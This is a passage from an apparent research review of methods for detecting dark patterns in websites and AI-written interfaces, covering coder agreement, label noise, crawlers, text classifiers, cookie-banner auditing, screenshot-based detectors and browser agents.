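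The choice of distance affects the result. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) describes a stricter measure that adds a penalty when two sets overlap without being identical. In the example above, it raises the distance for the deal banner to 0.67 and lowers alpha to 0.79. Hamming distance counts every label on the list, including those that neither coder used. With the 35 low-level patterns of the Gray ontology, the two coders would differ on only one label in 35 for the deal banner. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, point out that adding irrelevant labels to the list raises this raw agreement without making the coders more reliable. Jaccard distance avoids that problem, so it was a sensible choice for an ontology with many rarely used labels.

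A single alpha doesn't show which patterns the coders disagreed on, so *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends calculating agreement for each category. Sneaking and obstruction together made up only 74 of the 1,061 dark patterns in the AI-written components, so the coders could have disagreed badly on both without lowering the overall alpha much.

Some studies can't calculate an agreement coefficient. In *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces* (2026), coders explored simulated car dashboards and reported any dark patterns they found. Since they didn't all judge the same list of screens, a missing report could mean that a coder had rejected a label or had never opened that menu.

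### The model's explanation as evidence

Chen and colleagues' coders judged each component partly by the model's explanation of the component's design and trigger. The researchers asked for this explanation in the same prompt as the code and worded the questions so that the model would answer like a designer describing their work.

To label forced registration and forced sign-in, which they found 109 times, the coders needed the model's explanation of what made a form appear. Some forms, for example, would appear after a visitor had browsed "for a set time". The coders labelled a component "no way back", which they did 31 times, only if the model had described it as an overlay, because a visitor could leave an ordinary page with the browser's back button. Two identical forms could therefore receive different labels because of one sentence in the explanation.

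One could reasonably use such sentences as evidence, because a developer who receives code with instructions to show a form after the first item goes into the cart may well follow them, and the result would be manipulative. But developers don't usually ask for a design rationale, and Chen and colleagues observe that a model's ordinary reply mostly explains how to save and open the file. Asking for a rationale may also have changed the designs, because a model asked to justify its colours might choose ones that are easy to justify. Asking afterwards in a separate conversation would avoid this, but the answer would be even more of a guess about why the code looks as it does.

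The explanations also widened the definition of a dark pattern, most clearly in the 226 cases of colour psychology, which Chen and colleagues treat as a form of positive or negative framing. These included red buttons meant to create urgency and green ones that models explained as a way to "create a positive association" that would bring customers back. If both red and green can count, almost any strongly coloured button can be labelled a dark pattern once the model describes its effect in marketing terms. The same button on a human-made site would probably not be labelled one, because nobody would have described its effect.

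Colour psychology, forced registration or sign-in, and "no way back" together account for 366 of the 1,061 dark patterns, or about a third. A detector that sees only the page lacks some of the evidence behind these labels. It might learn to flag every bright button, or it might ignore them and score lower as a result. A better protocol would have coders label the page first, then read the explanation and record any labels they changed. Researchers could then score a page-only detector against the first set of labels and report the second set as well.

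### Agreement and validity

High agreement after training shows that people can apply a handbook consistently, but the handbook may still be wrong. If coders are taught that red buttons are manipulative, they will agree about red buttons whether or not the buttons manipulate anyone. Menzner and Leidner make the general point that agreement does not prove labels valid, though low agreement can reveal unclear guidelines.

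Koçyiğit provides a more informative test by comparing labels from two separate groups. In an earlier study, 14 experts had labelled 74 screenshots of human-made interfaces, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.57. Three experts from Koçyiğit's own team then labelled the same screenshots and reached 0.87. The kappa between the two groups' final labels was 0.68. Koçyiğit's team agreed with each other more than with the earlier group, as one would expect if part of their agreement came from shared habits. Still, 0.68 is well above chance, so the labels don't just reflect one team's conventions.

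The three experts disagreed much more with the largest existing dataset of mobile app screenshots. They relabelled a random sample without using the dataset's definitions, and accepted 28 of the 30 "not dark" labels (93.33%) but only 21 of the 68 "dark" ones (30.88%). The dataset counts some screens as dark because the close button is small or one option stands out more than another. Koçyiğit objects that visual hierarchy is a basic principle of interface design that helps people navigate the options.

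The experts' judgments are also open to dispute. They applied a narrower definition, and a regulator or phone user might accept some of the 47 rejected labels. But even a detector that reproduced the dataset's labels perfectly would have a precision of only 31% by the experts' standard.

Some disagreement is also legitimate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that certain components "remained controversial" after all their discussions, and that whether these were manipulative could depend on personal perception. A majority vote reduces such disagreement to a yes or no. Publishing the individual votes would show which components all three coders found manipulative and which split them two to one.

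### What noisy labels do to a detector's score

Errors in the labels can make a good detector look bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 2,000 components contain a certain pattern and a perfect detector flags exactly those 80. Human coders miss 10% of the real cases and wrongly label 5% of the clean components, so they mark 72 real cases and 96 clean ones, 168 in all. Measured against their labels, the perfect detector has a precision of 72/80, or 90%, and a recall of 72/168, or 43%. Its F1 is 0.58, and at the same error rates it would be lower for a rarer pattern, because there would be more false labels for each real case.

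Noisy labels can also make a bad detector look good. If coders consistently label bright buttons as manipulative, a detector that looks only for bright buttons will share their mistakes and score well. Agreement between coders is therefore not a ceiling on a detector's score, as Menzner and Leidner note. When a detector matches the majority vote better than any single coder does, the score alone doesn't show whether the vote cancelled out individual slips or the detector learned the coders' common bias.

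Koçyiğit tested three open-source screenshot-reading models on the large mobile dataset and on the team's own expert-labelled dataset. The models performed much worse on the second. The datasets differ in their images, label definitions and mix of patterns as well as in label quality, so the size of the drop doesn't measure label noise. About three-quarters of the mobile dataset is labelled "not dark", which also makes high accuracy easier to reach on it.

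Researchers can estimate the effect of label noise by having new coders relabel a random sample without seeing the detector's output. Rechecking only the cases where the detector and the labels disagree would take less work, but it would bias the result, because it could only correct label errors that count against the detector and would miss cases where both are wrong. Researchers can also score a detector separately on cases where the coders were unanimous and cases where they were divided. A detector that fails on unanimous cases has a real defect, but the output of one that fails only on divided cases may just match the minority's labels.

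## What can crawlers and text classifiers find?

Labelling by hand is too slow for thousands of websites, so researchers have automated parts of it. A crawler is a program that visits web pages and records their contents, and a text classifier is a model that sorts phrases into categories. Together they are good at finding manipulative wording, but they can rarely check whether it is true, and they miss most manipulation through colour, layout or omission. Researchers built these tools for live websites, which are mostly human-made.

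### Simulated shopping on 11,000 sites

The approach goes back to *Dark Patterns at Scale*, a 2019 study that narrowed a list of 361,102 popular websites to 19,455 English-language shops. Its crawler searched each shop for product pages by following the links most likely to lead to them, and it took an "Add to cart" button as confirmation that it had found one. It collected 53,180 product pages from 11,286 shops.

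A second crawler simulated a purchase from each product page. It chose options such as size, put the product in the cart and continued to the checkout, but never paid. In a test on 100 product pages, it reached the checkout from 66. It filled the cart from another 14 but got no further, usually because the product had complicated options, such as the dimensions of a rug.

The crawler split the pages into about 13 million segments, which are small blocks of visible text such as a button label or a line under the price. The researchers replaced all numbers with a placeholder, so that "Only 3 left" and "Only 7 left" became the same string, and removed duplicates. An algorithm then grouped the remaining 1.3 million segments into 10,277 clusters based on the words they contained.

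The clustering only grouped similar phrases so that researchers could read them faster and identify the dark patterns themselves. One researcher scanned the clusters and kept 1,768 that might contain a dark pattern. Two researchers coded 200 of these, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, and one researcher coded the rest. The kappa measures agreement only on the coding, so it would not reveal any dark patterns that the first researcher had discarded.

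Low-stock messages, countdown timers and notices about other shoppers' activity made up 74% of the 1,818 dark patterns in the final count. The count included only five hidden costs and seven products slipped into the cart, perhaps partly because the crawler had trouble reaching the checkout, where late charges appear. The crawl left out visual tricks, anything that happens after a purchase, and home, search and account-creation pages. The lack of account-creation pages matters for a comparison with AI-written shops, because account creation was among the worst components in Chen and colleagues' audit.

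A crawler can also trace a dark pattern to its supplier. The researchers searched the recorded network traffic for the names and places in messages such as "Jane from Washington, DC just purchased this product" to find which company's server had sent them. They identified 22 suppliers, whose code was on 1,066 of the shops. Two of them openly advertised that they could generate fake orders.

### Classifying phrases

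Yada, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Dark patterns in e-commerce*, used the crawl's results to train classifiers. They removed empty and duplicate entries, which left 1,178 dark-pattern phrases, and added 1,178 ordinary phrases from the same shops. They then fine-tuned several language models, which means they trained existing models further to tell the two kinds of phrase apart. Each model turns a phrase into a list of numbers, and an added final layer uses those numbers to classify the phrase as a dark pattern or not. Training adjusts the model so that its classifications match the labels as closely as possible.

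The best model, a version of RoBERTa, classified 97.5% of phrases correctly when repeatedly trained on four-fifths of the data and tested on the rest. Logistic regression on word counts, a much simpler method that ignores word order, reached 96.1%. *Detecting dark patterns in shopping websites* reports a similarly small gap, with 97% for a language model and about 95–96% for simpler models. Individual words seem to be almost enough to classify these phrases.

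That is partly because the ordinary phrases, such as "International Shipping Policy" and "Clothes, Shoes & Accessories", are easy to distinguish from sales pressure. A harder test would include harmless phrases that share vocabulary with dark patterns, such as "only available in blue". Dark patterns also make up half of the test phrases, a far higher share than on a real page, which inflates precision.

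*Why is the User Interface a Dark Pattern?* (Yada, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2024) examined which words influence such a classifier. It used SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution by measuring how the model's output changes with different combinations of words. Words such as "low", "few", "last", "limited" and "only" made the classifier more likely to label text a dark pattern. So did "yes" and "no", presumably because of decline buttons such as "No thanks. I don't like free things". The fourth most influential term was "port", which has no obvious connection to manipulation and may be a fragment of a longer word.

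A classifier of this kind can't distinguish a true stock message from a false one. A shop with two pairs of shoes left and a shop with two thousand can both display "only 2 left", and the classifier has to label both messages the same way because the words are identical. Only the false message is a dark pattern under the Gray ontology's definition, so the classifier must be wrong about one of the shops, however well it was trained. The crawl data records which messages the researchers had found to be deceptive, but the 2022 dataset labels all the messages as dark patterns.

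An auditor has to watch how a message changes to expose it as false. The crawl found 17 shops this way. Sixteen lowered the stock figure on a fixed, recurring schedule, and the other generated a random number each time the page loaded. A shop could still escape detection by lowering a false figure at irregular intervals. The practitioners interviewed by Rossi and Parkin explained that no tool can verify a stock level from the page alone, so a regulator may have to request records from the business or carry out an audit.

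### Cookie banners: comparing words with behaviour

Cookie banners are easier to check because the browser records what happens after a click. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in the visitor's browser, and some cookies track people from site to site. Websites show the banners because European law generally requires consent for tracking cookies.

Early classifiers were poor at detecting manipulative design. *Automated detection of dark patterns in cookie banners* (2022) tested one on 300 news sites, using hand-collected features such as the number of clicks needed to refuse cookies. Its accuracy ranged from 50% for obstruction to 72% for nagging.

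UMBRA, the system presented in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, relies on fixed rules. It opens a site, finds the cookie banner and sorts the controls by function, such as accepting, refusing or closing. It then searches the text for predefined phrases, measures visual features such as the contrast between buttons, and counts clicks. It also records the site's cookies when the page loads and again after it accepts, refuses or closes the banner.

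UMBRA checks for ten dark patterns from earlier research and nine new ones. The researchers ran it on 14,000 popular sites in 2025: 10,000 from a global ranking, 2,000 from the EU and 2,000 with addresses ending in .us. About 12,100 of these loaded, and UMBRA found banners on 1,960. The accuracy figures below come from a separate test on 500 hand-labelled sites, and the last three columns give the share of banners with each new pattern, calculated from the published counts:

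| New pattern | Accuracy | EU (838 banners) | US (84) | Global (1,038) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation of what cookies are | 99.4% | >99% | 98% | >99% |
| No stated purpose | 96.8% | 51% | 63% | 39% |
| Payment required to refuse | 99.0% | 9% | 4% | 4% |
| No way to withdraw consent | 97.8% | 43% | 55% | 41% |
| Withdrawing consent is hard | 96.8% | 33% | 38% | 42% |
| Cookies set before consent | not given | 45% | 83% | 69% |
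| Unclear legal basis | 92.4% | 20% | 11% | 25% |
| Cookies remain after refusal | not given | 23% | 25% | 24% |
| Refusing takes more clicks than accepting | 97.4% | 62% | 63% | 59% |

The paper's headline accuracy of 99% therefore holds for only two of the nine patterns. One is failing to explain cookies, which 490 of the 500 test sites did, so a program that flagged every banner would have scored 98%. The other is requiring payment to refuse, where the test had just 26 real cases. UMBRA found 24 of them and raised three false alarms. The labels also came from UMBRA's own snapshots, so the test doesn't show how many banners UMBRA missed.

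The paper also reports that withdrawing consent is hard on 57% of EU banners, compared with 38% in the US and 41% globally. But the EU figure appears to leave out banners that offer no way to withdraw, while the other two include them. If all three left them out, the shares would be 57% in the EU, 84% in the US and 70% globally, and the EU would have the lowest rate instead of the highest.

The results for the older patterns are harder to believe. UMBRA found no banners that highlighted the accept button, lacked a way to refuse, or hid refusal behind a "more options" button. Yet it found that refusing took more clicks than accepting on about 60% of banners, which would normally require at least one of these designs. The researchers attribute the disappearance of accept-only banners to fines, but a fault in UMBRA's detection rules seems a more likely explanation for so many zeros.

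The cookie checks are UMBRA's most valuable addition. A text classifier would find nothing wrong with a banner that has a clear "Reject all" button, even if the button did nothing. UMBRA clicks the button, waits 30 seconds and checks which cookies are present. Anyone can repeat this test, and its result suits regulators better than a probability from a classifier, since one of Rossi and Parkin's interviewees stressed that "you need to capture it in order to prove" a violation.

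A site may need a cookie to remember that a user refused cookies, so one that remains after refusal isn't necessarily a violation. The published rule flags a banner if any cookies remain, although the researchers also used a list of known tracking companies to analyse the cookies. In the smaller evaluation, 58% of sites still set cookies from other companies after a refusal, whereas the large crawl flagged only 23–25% of banners. The paper does not explain the difference. The researchers validated the two cookie patterns by checking that a simpler crawler collected the same cookies. This confirms that UMBRA records cookies correctly but doesn't test whether it correctly identifies violations.

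### Rules with thresholds

DarkPatternDetector, described by Pandey (2026), in *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces*, applies numerical limits to a page's layout and text. An element first has to match one of five categories, such as obstruction or urgency. The program then checks three measurements:

- Salience is an element's size multiplied by its colour contrast. The limit is two standard deviations above the average for the page.
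- Path interference is the number of extra clicks needed to finish a task. More than three counts as obstruction.
- Escape visibility concerns the close button, which fails if it is less than 30% opaque or lies outside the visible part of the page.

For text, a language model estimates the probability that a passage is deceptive. The program flags the passage if that probability is at least 0.75 and the passage has either a strongly negative tone or at least two urgent words per 20. A guilt-inducing decline button could meet the tone threshold. A short sale banner could easily meet the urgency threshold, since a ten-word banner needs only one urgent word. The program would not flag a cheerful, unhurried sales pitch, however misleading it was.

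Rules like these are easy to inspect, because a developer can see which limit an element exceeded. But exceeding a limit is only weak evidence of manipulation. A large, bright checkout button may exceed the salience limit because it is the main button on the page. Four extra clicks may be reasonable for closing a bank account but excessive for leaving a mailing list.

Pandey tested the program on 2,100 web pages, half of which contained dark patterns, and reports a precision of 91% and a recall of 88%. Pandey had used 500 harmless pages to set the program's limits so that fewer than 5% of them would trigger a false alarm. In the test, the reported false alarm rate was about 7%, and the rate calculated from the precision and recall is nearly 9%. Typical false alarms were assertive marketing pop-ups, cookie banners and introductory screens for new users. The program could also mistake a slow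 network for a deliberate delay. It missed patterns that appeared only after several clicks and purely graphical tricks such as misleading gradients.

Pandey's test pages came from online shops, educational sites, software services and games. Despite the paper's title, Pandey does not describe them as AI-generated, so the results are evidence about web pages in general.

### What carries over to AI-written code

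An auditor of AI-written code has the source before anyone visits the page. The auditor doesn't need to find product pages or get a crawler through the checkout, and can read the text of a pop-up that would appear only later. Some claims that took days of repeat visits to check become easier to test. Yada, Matsumoto and colleagues describe a shop whose six-minute countdown restarted whenever a visitor returned. If a model wrote such a timer, the code would show that it restarts each time the page loads. The code would also show whether "only 2 left" came from a stock database or was typed into the page, as would be expected in a mock-up of an invented shop. The auditor would still have to find out whether the developer meant to replace the typed number with a real one.

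Existing text classifiers are poorly suited to the rest of the problem. They were trained on the 2019 crawl, which recorded few visual tricks, whereas interface interference dominated in Chen and colleagues' AI-written components. A classifier could probably catch a deal banner with pushy wording, but not a colour chosen to create urgency.

Code contains some information about emphasis. The program in *Dark Patterns in the Interaction with Cookie Banners* (2021) reads the CSS of the "accept" and "reject" buttons and warns the user if they look too different. This works because a cookie banner has two known options to compare. A single bright button is harder to judge from its code because its prominence depends on everything around it. Very different code can also produce the same appearance, so the detector in *Automatically Detecting Online Deceptive Patterns* (2024) works from screenshots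 instead.

Omissions are even harder to detect, because a missing close button leaves no phrase to classify and no opacity to measure. Sun and colleagues found that even browser agents, which can explore a site step by step, have more trouble with patterns they must infer from something missing. UMBRA can detect when a cookie banner states no purpose or offers no way to withdraw consent, because privacy law and official guidance set out what the banner should contain. For shop components, an auditor would first need a catalogue of standard functions, such as a close button on every overlay.

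## What can models that read screenshots find?

A screenshot shows a button's size, colour and surroundings, so detectors that read screenshots can look for the visual manipulation that text classifiers miss. In tests, they recognise wording and familiar controls well. They are usually worse at judging whether one option looks more prominent than another, and they can't tell whether a claim is true. Nearly all the evidence comes from human-made websites and apps.

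### Recent tests of general models

Many current language models accept images as well as text, so the simplest detector is a general model given a screenshot and a question. *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*, from July 2026, tested one such model before training it for the task. The model received the source code and a screenshot of each of 500 pages. Its F1 score was 77% on hidden costs, which are explicit in the code, but 0% on controls with too little contrast, 0% on content that doesn't fit its container, and 4% on uneven spacing. The researchers conclude that the model relied on the code and made little use of the screenshot.

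*DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of how dark patterns affect browser agents, asked several models to name any dark pattern in the screenshots and text from each step of a task. Every model correctly identified a dark pattern at least once in 63% or more of the tasks that contained one. Accuracy on individual steps ranged from 32% to 71% across models. A high score is easier to reach on the task measure because one correct identification is enough and false alarms don't count.

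Models seem to be particularly weak at detecting small visual differences. *Pattern over Pixels* (2026) had five models write code from screenshots in which one item of a repeated series had been altered. The models tended to write the regular series anyway, for about 70% of altered cards and 80% of altered text, and did so more often when the change was harder to see. They may have noticed some of the irregularities and corrected them, so this isn't a direct test of auditing. But a pricing table with one slightly larger plan is also an irregular series, and a detector that reads it as regular will miss the emphasis.

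As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the latest models on the datasets behind the four purpose-built detectors described below. Three of these detectors use language models from 2024, and newer models might do better in the same role.

### AidUI: rules for ten patterns

Mansur, Salma and colleagues (2023), in *AidUI*, presented an early detector that doesn't use a language model at all. It has four steps:

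1. An image-recognition model looks for six kinds of icon, such as rating stars and toggle switches. Each icon suggests one or two patterns. A toggle that is already on, for example, suggests a default choice.
2. A text reader extracts the words and their positions.
3. The program compares the words with hand-written phrase rules, such as "only [number] in stock". Where the wording matches, it checks whether that part of the screen is mostly dark or mostly bright and how large it is compared with its neighbours.
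4. It gives one point each for matching wording, matching wording nearby, opposite brightness and different size. If there is a relevant icon, it supplies a fifth of the final score. The program then reports up to two patterns.

Two of the researchers labelled 501 screenshots of human-made apps and websites, and found 301 dark patterns on 258 of them. AidUI's precision was 66%, its recall 67% and its F1 0.65. It did best on messages about other shoppers' activity and about high demand, with an F1 of 0.89 for each, although the test had only 10 and 5 examples, respectively. It did worst on disguised adverts, with an F1 of 0.41. It raised false alarms on 36 of the 243 clean screenshots (15%).

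The researchers then switched off parts of AidUI to see what each contributed. On websites, the phrase rules alone reached an F1 of 0.70, and adding size and brightness raised it to 0.79. On mobile apps, the phrase rules alone reached only 0.27, adding size raised this to 0.60, and brightness added nothing. AidUI considers size and brightness only after the wording has matched a rule, so it will miss a lopsided choice if the rules don't cover its wording.

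### AutoBot: turning the picture into a table

AutoBot, the detector in *Automatically Detecting Online Deceptive Patterns*, replaces the phrase rules with a language model but doesn't give that model the image. Its researchers had found that general models misread colours. GPT-4.5 wrongly described the "Reject All" button on one cookie notice as less prominent than the button next to it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro described two similar buttons as visually distinct.

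AutoBot's first stage therefore converts the screenshot into a table. A text reader finds each block of text and records its position and height. Another program takes the most common colour in the block as the background and the second most common as the font colour. A separate model finds buttons, checkboxes, radio buttons and toggles, and records whether the last three are on or off. AutoBot then matches these controls to the text.

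In the second stage, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the table and gives each row a label and a reason. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking rechecks the labels on sites with flagged rows, because the first model alone raised too many false alarms.

Suppose that a cookie banner has a bright "Accept" button beside a faint "Decline" link. With invented values, the table might contain these rows:

| Element | Text | Position (pixels from left, top) | Text height | Background | Font colour |
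|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | Accept | 900, 640 | 18 | Blue (#0B57D0) | White (#FFFFFF) |
| Text | Decline | 1,010, 643 | 12 | White (#FFFFFF) | Light grey (#BBBBBB) |

The correct label is "nudge", AutoBot's term for a design that steers the user towards one option. To reach it, the second stage needs the words "Accept" and "Decline", their sizes and colours, and positions close enough to show that they answer the same question. By the usual accessibility formula, the contrast between text and background is about 6.4 to 1 for "Accept" and 1.9 to 1 for "Decline". The table doesn't include these ratios, so the language model has to infer the difference from the colour values. It also has to guess that "Decline" is clickable, because the first stage doesn't recognise links.

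An error in the first stage can change the verdict. The faintness that makes the design manipulative also makes "Decline" harder for the text reader to find. If the row for "Decline" is missing from the table, the banner appears to offer no way to refuse, and the second stage will probably label it "forced action". A developer who acted on that label would add a decline link that already exists. If the colour program instead merges the pale grey with the white background, the contrast disappears and the banner may pass as harmless. The researchers noticed Gemini using "nudge" and "forced action" interchangeably on cookie notices, but they don't attribute this to missing rows.

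AutoBot builds its table from text, so the table may also omit a close button drawn as an icon. A sign-up form with such a button could then produce the same table as a form that users can't close.

The main test used 1,152 human-made websites: 555 from the 2019 shopping crawl and 597 other popular sites. Two researchers both labelled the same 100 sites, with a kappa of 0.89, and divided the rest between them. They found ten types of dark pattern in 1,779 of about 24,400 table rows. AutoBot detected dark patterns with a precision of 90%, a recall of 97% and an F1 of 0.93. These figures imply roughly 190 false alarms, or about one for every six pages. AutoBot scored highest on the guilt-inducing decline option (0.97) and lowest on the preselected option (0.76), which had only 18 test examples. It scored 0.83 on nudges.

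These results are good but need qualification. Like a text classifier, AutoBot can't tell a false stock message from a true one, so its F1 of 0.95 for scarcity and urgency measures only how well it recognises such messages. The labels also appear to be attached to rows of AutoBot's own table. If so, a faint link that the first stage left out of the table would not count as a miss.

The second stage needs a capable language model even when the facts are in the table. When the researchers substituted two much smaller models, the F1 for nudges fell from 0.83 to 0.47 with one and 0.17 with the other.

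One reason for the two-stage design may be out of date. The open model Molmo located only 42% of the controls on human-made shopping pages, while AutoBot's control detector, trained on 62,000 screenshots of AI-written sites, located 91%. TesterArmy's *we benchmarked 10 vision models on clicking what they see* reports that three newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, located every target in a screening round. That round covered only two screens, and finding a button is easier than judging its prominence.

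### DPGuard: asking about 21 patterns at once

DPGuard, the detector in *50 Shades of Deceptive Patterns* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2025), gives screenshots directly to a multimodal model. To save money, it first uses a small image classifier, ResNet101, to filter out screens that look clean. GPT-4o then receives the remaining screenshots with definitions of 21 patterns and names those it finds.

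The researchers couldn't train GPT-4o on their images, so they improved its prompt instead. In each of 25 rounds, GPT-4o proposed new versions of the prompt, and the researchers scored each version on 100 sample images and kept the best. The final prompt included instructions to check colour contrast and to compare the main button with less prominent options. The new prompt raised GPT-4o's micro-averaged F1, which pools all verdicts and so gives common categories more weight, from 0.50 to 0.53. Its macro-averaged F1, which weights every category equally, rose from 0.35 to 0.41.

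The dataset combines older collections with 1,666 new images, for a total of 6,725 screenshots of human-made apps and websites. About half are clean. Shi and colleagues report neither how many people labelled them nor how far the labellers agreed. The test covered 19 of the 21 patterns:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro average | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Macro average | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

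On websites alone, the micro-averaged F1 was 0.50 and the macro average was 0.35. Disguised adverts had the highest F1, at 0.81. Among patterns with at least 20 examples, obstacles to comparing prices had the lowest, at 0.24. Preselected options scored 0.28 despite having 413 examples. "False hierarchy", the category for a bright "Accept" beside a faint "Decline", scored 0.44.

Even these scores probably overstate DPGuard's performance. The micro average counts "no dark pattern" as a category, so recognising clean screens raises DPGuard's score. The test also used as many images as the whole dataset contains, which suggests that it included the 60% used to train the filter. This may explain why the F1 for clean mobile screens was 0.98, when the filter alone had scored 0.88 on clean images outside its training data. The macro average, however, may be too low, because it seems to count the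 two untested patterns as zeros. Leaving them out would raise it from 0.35 to 0.38 on websites.

Shi and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as the filter. It caught 80% of the manipulative screens, but only 38% of its flags were correct, compared with 86% for ResNet101. Most of that gap arises because the two models were tested on different mixes of images. The published rates imply that about 16% of GPT-4o's test images were manipulative, compared with 48% of ResNet101's. On ResNet101's mix, about 75% of GPT-4o's flags would have been correct.

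Another weakness of the filter is that it shrinks each image. Models of this type usually work with images 224 pixels wide. At that size, a 50-pixel link on a 1,280-pixel page is about nine pixels wide, too small to read. *Don't Click That* keeps its screenshots large, at an average of 2,156 by 1,287 pixels, so that the models can read small text.

### DeceptiLens: one pattern at a time, with reasons

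*DeceptiLens* (Kocyigit, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o for a narrower task, checking whether a screenshot contains one particular pattern. The program first searches two academic papers, one of them the Gray ontology, for a relevant definition or example and adds it to the prompt. GPT-4o then lists its observations, reasons step by step and gives a verdict with a quotation from the retrieved source. For a privacy page with every option switched on, it listed the settings, reasoned that users would have to act to protect themselves, and classified the page as using bad defaults.

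The test covered 13 patterns in nine groups. Its 74 screenshots came from online collections, research papers and official reports, and included harmless lookalikes. Three of 14 academic experts judged each one. (Koçyiğit's team later relabelled the same set.) The published percentages imply the following counts:

| Experts' verdict | Screenshots | Flagged by DeceptiLens |
|---|---|---|
| Dark pattern, unanimous | 38 | 38 |
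| Dark pattern, two to one | 13 | 11 |
| Clean, two to one | 8 | 7 |
| Clean, unanimous | 15 | 6 |

DeceptiLens found every dark pattern on which the experts were unanimous, but it also flagged 13 of the 23 screenshots that most experts considered clean. These counts give a precision of 79%, a recall of 96% and an F1 of 0.87. A program that always answered "yes" would score 0.82. The paper reports an overall accuracy of 90.54%, but its figures for the unanimous and divided cases combine to about 80%, so they can't all be correct. The paper gives no scores for individual patterns.

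### Does a good explanation mean a correct label?

Each expert also rated five of DeceptiLens's explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. The median was 5 for clarity and correctness, and 4 for completeness and for how easily a reader could verify the explanation. The lowest medians were 3. Explanations about hidden costs or items added to the basket received this median for correctness, and those about countdowns and limited-time offers received it for how easily a reader could verify them.

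The experts' comments were more critical. One explanation described a ticked checkbox, and an expert replied that "the checkbox is not preticked". Another expert objected that an explanation assumed a claim was false. A third complained that the phrase "may make users feel" is so cautious that it might always be true. Experts liked the references to research papers. One said "since I know the paper I trust", but recognizing a paper is a poor reason to accept a verdict about a screenshot.

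A persuasive explanation is weak evidence that the label is correct. The median explanation received the top mark for correctness, yet DeceptiLens disagreed with most of the experts on 15 of the 74 screenshots. Kocyigit and colleagues don't compare the ratings for right and wrong verdicts, so it is unclear whether the experts could tell them apart. An explanation also can't reveal a pattern that the detector missed. Sun and colleagues found that their browser agent explained its findings accurately for every type of pattern, including types it often failed to detect.

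A model's explanations are more useful when a person can check their claims. An auditor can quickly see whether a box is ticked or a link is grey, but not whether the design "may make users feel" rushed. Kocyigit and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before they see the model's. Earlier research found that this reduces overreliance, though users like it less.

### What one screenshot cannot show

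AutoBot excludes patterns that depend on time or interaction, such as repeated interruptions, subscriptions that are hard to cancel, and items that a shop adds to the basket without asking. DPGuard includes all three in its list but left the basket pattern out of its test. A single image can at best suggest such a pattern, because it doesn't show whether a pop-up is the first or the fifth, or how many pages follow a cancellation page.

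Even for a single page, a screenshot shows that a box is ticked but not whether the site or the user ticked it. It also doesn't show whether a countdown restarts or whether the site respects a cookie refusal. Several of DeceptiLens's experts said they, too, needed more than a screenshot to judge some designs.

A screenshot of an AI-written sign-up form doesn't show whether clicking outside the form would close it. If a screenshot shows only an isolated component, it also leaves out the rest of the page, which affects how prominent a button looks. None of the four main test sets was designed to measure performance on AI-written pages. Deceptive Patterns describes a newer test that includes 200 images generated with GPT-4.1, in matched manipulative and clean versions.

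Matched versions are useful because a detector could otherwise score well by flagging every cookie banner. In the "Accept" and "Decline" example, the two versions would have the same wording and layout and differ only in the appearance of "Decline". A detector that flags both is responding to the banner rather than the faint link. *DiffSpot* (2026) uses a similar method to test general visual perception, with 3,900 pairs of web screenshots that differ in one style property and 500 identical pairs.

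## Can a browser agent find what a screenshot misses?

A browser agent is a language model that operates a web browser by clicking, typing and reading pages. It can follow a process from start to finish, so it can look for dark patterns that no single screenshot shows. In the main test so far, an agent found about three-quarters of the dark patterns that human coders labelled in such processes, and 88% of its flags were correct. It was much worse at noticing disguised or omitted information. The evidence comes from human-made sites and apps.

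### Patterns that exist only across steps

Amazon's process for cancelling a Prime membership is a well-known example of manipulative design that spans several pages. Gray, Mildner and Gairola (2023), in *Getting Trapped in Amazon's "Iliad Flow"*, reconstructed the five-page process from screenshots in a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission. On the first pages, users could keep the membership, ask for a reminder later or continue cancelling, and anyone who chose either of the first two had to start again to cancel. A screenshot of one page would show a prominent "Remind Me Later" button, but not the similar offers on the pages that follow.

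Sometimes the problem is where a button leads, which an auditor can find out only by pressing it. *Staying at the Roach Motel* (2023) describes the German newspaper Rheinische Post's cancellation process, in which pressing a white "Return" button ended the cancellation.

As with the florist's late "Care & Handling" charge, an auditor sometimes has to compare two moments in a purchase. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) presents WebDecept, a tool that inserts manipulative designs into test shops partway through a purchase. In one case, a mandatory donation appears in the cart. The donation is visible, but an auditor has to remember what the shopper chose to tell that it wasn't requested. Contradictory instructions also require comparison. If one page accepts requests by email and another accepts only a web form, an auditor has to see both pages to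 notice the conflict.

An auditor can count some of this friction. *Redesigning Trust* (2026) compares the steps, prompts and inputs needed to join a service with those needed to leave it. In its illustrative example, leaving takes three more steps and two more prompts. The auditor has to see both processes from start to finish to make this comparison.

*From Exploration to Revelation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes AppRay, an early system for this kind of audit. GPT-4 carried out tasks in 100 Android apps, such as going through the notification settings, while a second program explored the apps more or less at random. A separate detector then compared neighbouring screens. The comparison helps to classify pop-ups that ask for a rating, which are nagging if they interrupt the user but not if the user has just tapped "rate". GPT-4 completed 75% of its tasks overall, but only 30%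 of those that involved taking a product to the checkout. The detector found just 17% of the bait-and-switch cases, in which an action has an unrelated result, such as opening an advert. It had few multi-screen examples to learn from, since only 149 of the 2,185 labelled dark patterns involved more than one screen.

### Requesting personal data from 456 companies

Sun and colleagues gave a browser agent a harder task, the data requests that people can make under the California Consumer Privacy Act, for which each company builds its own process. They took data brokers' websites from California's official registry and excluded the 19 they couldn't reach, which left 456. They tested the agent on the 100 sites their coders had labelled and ran it on the other 356 in February 2026.

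The agent used GPT-5 to read pages and choose actions, and an open-source framework called browser-use to carry them out in Chrome. Its instructions followed the same route that a person had taken for the human labels:

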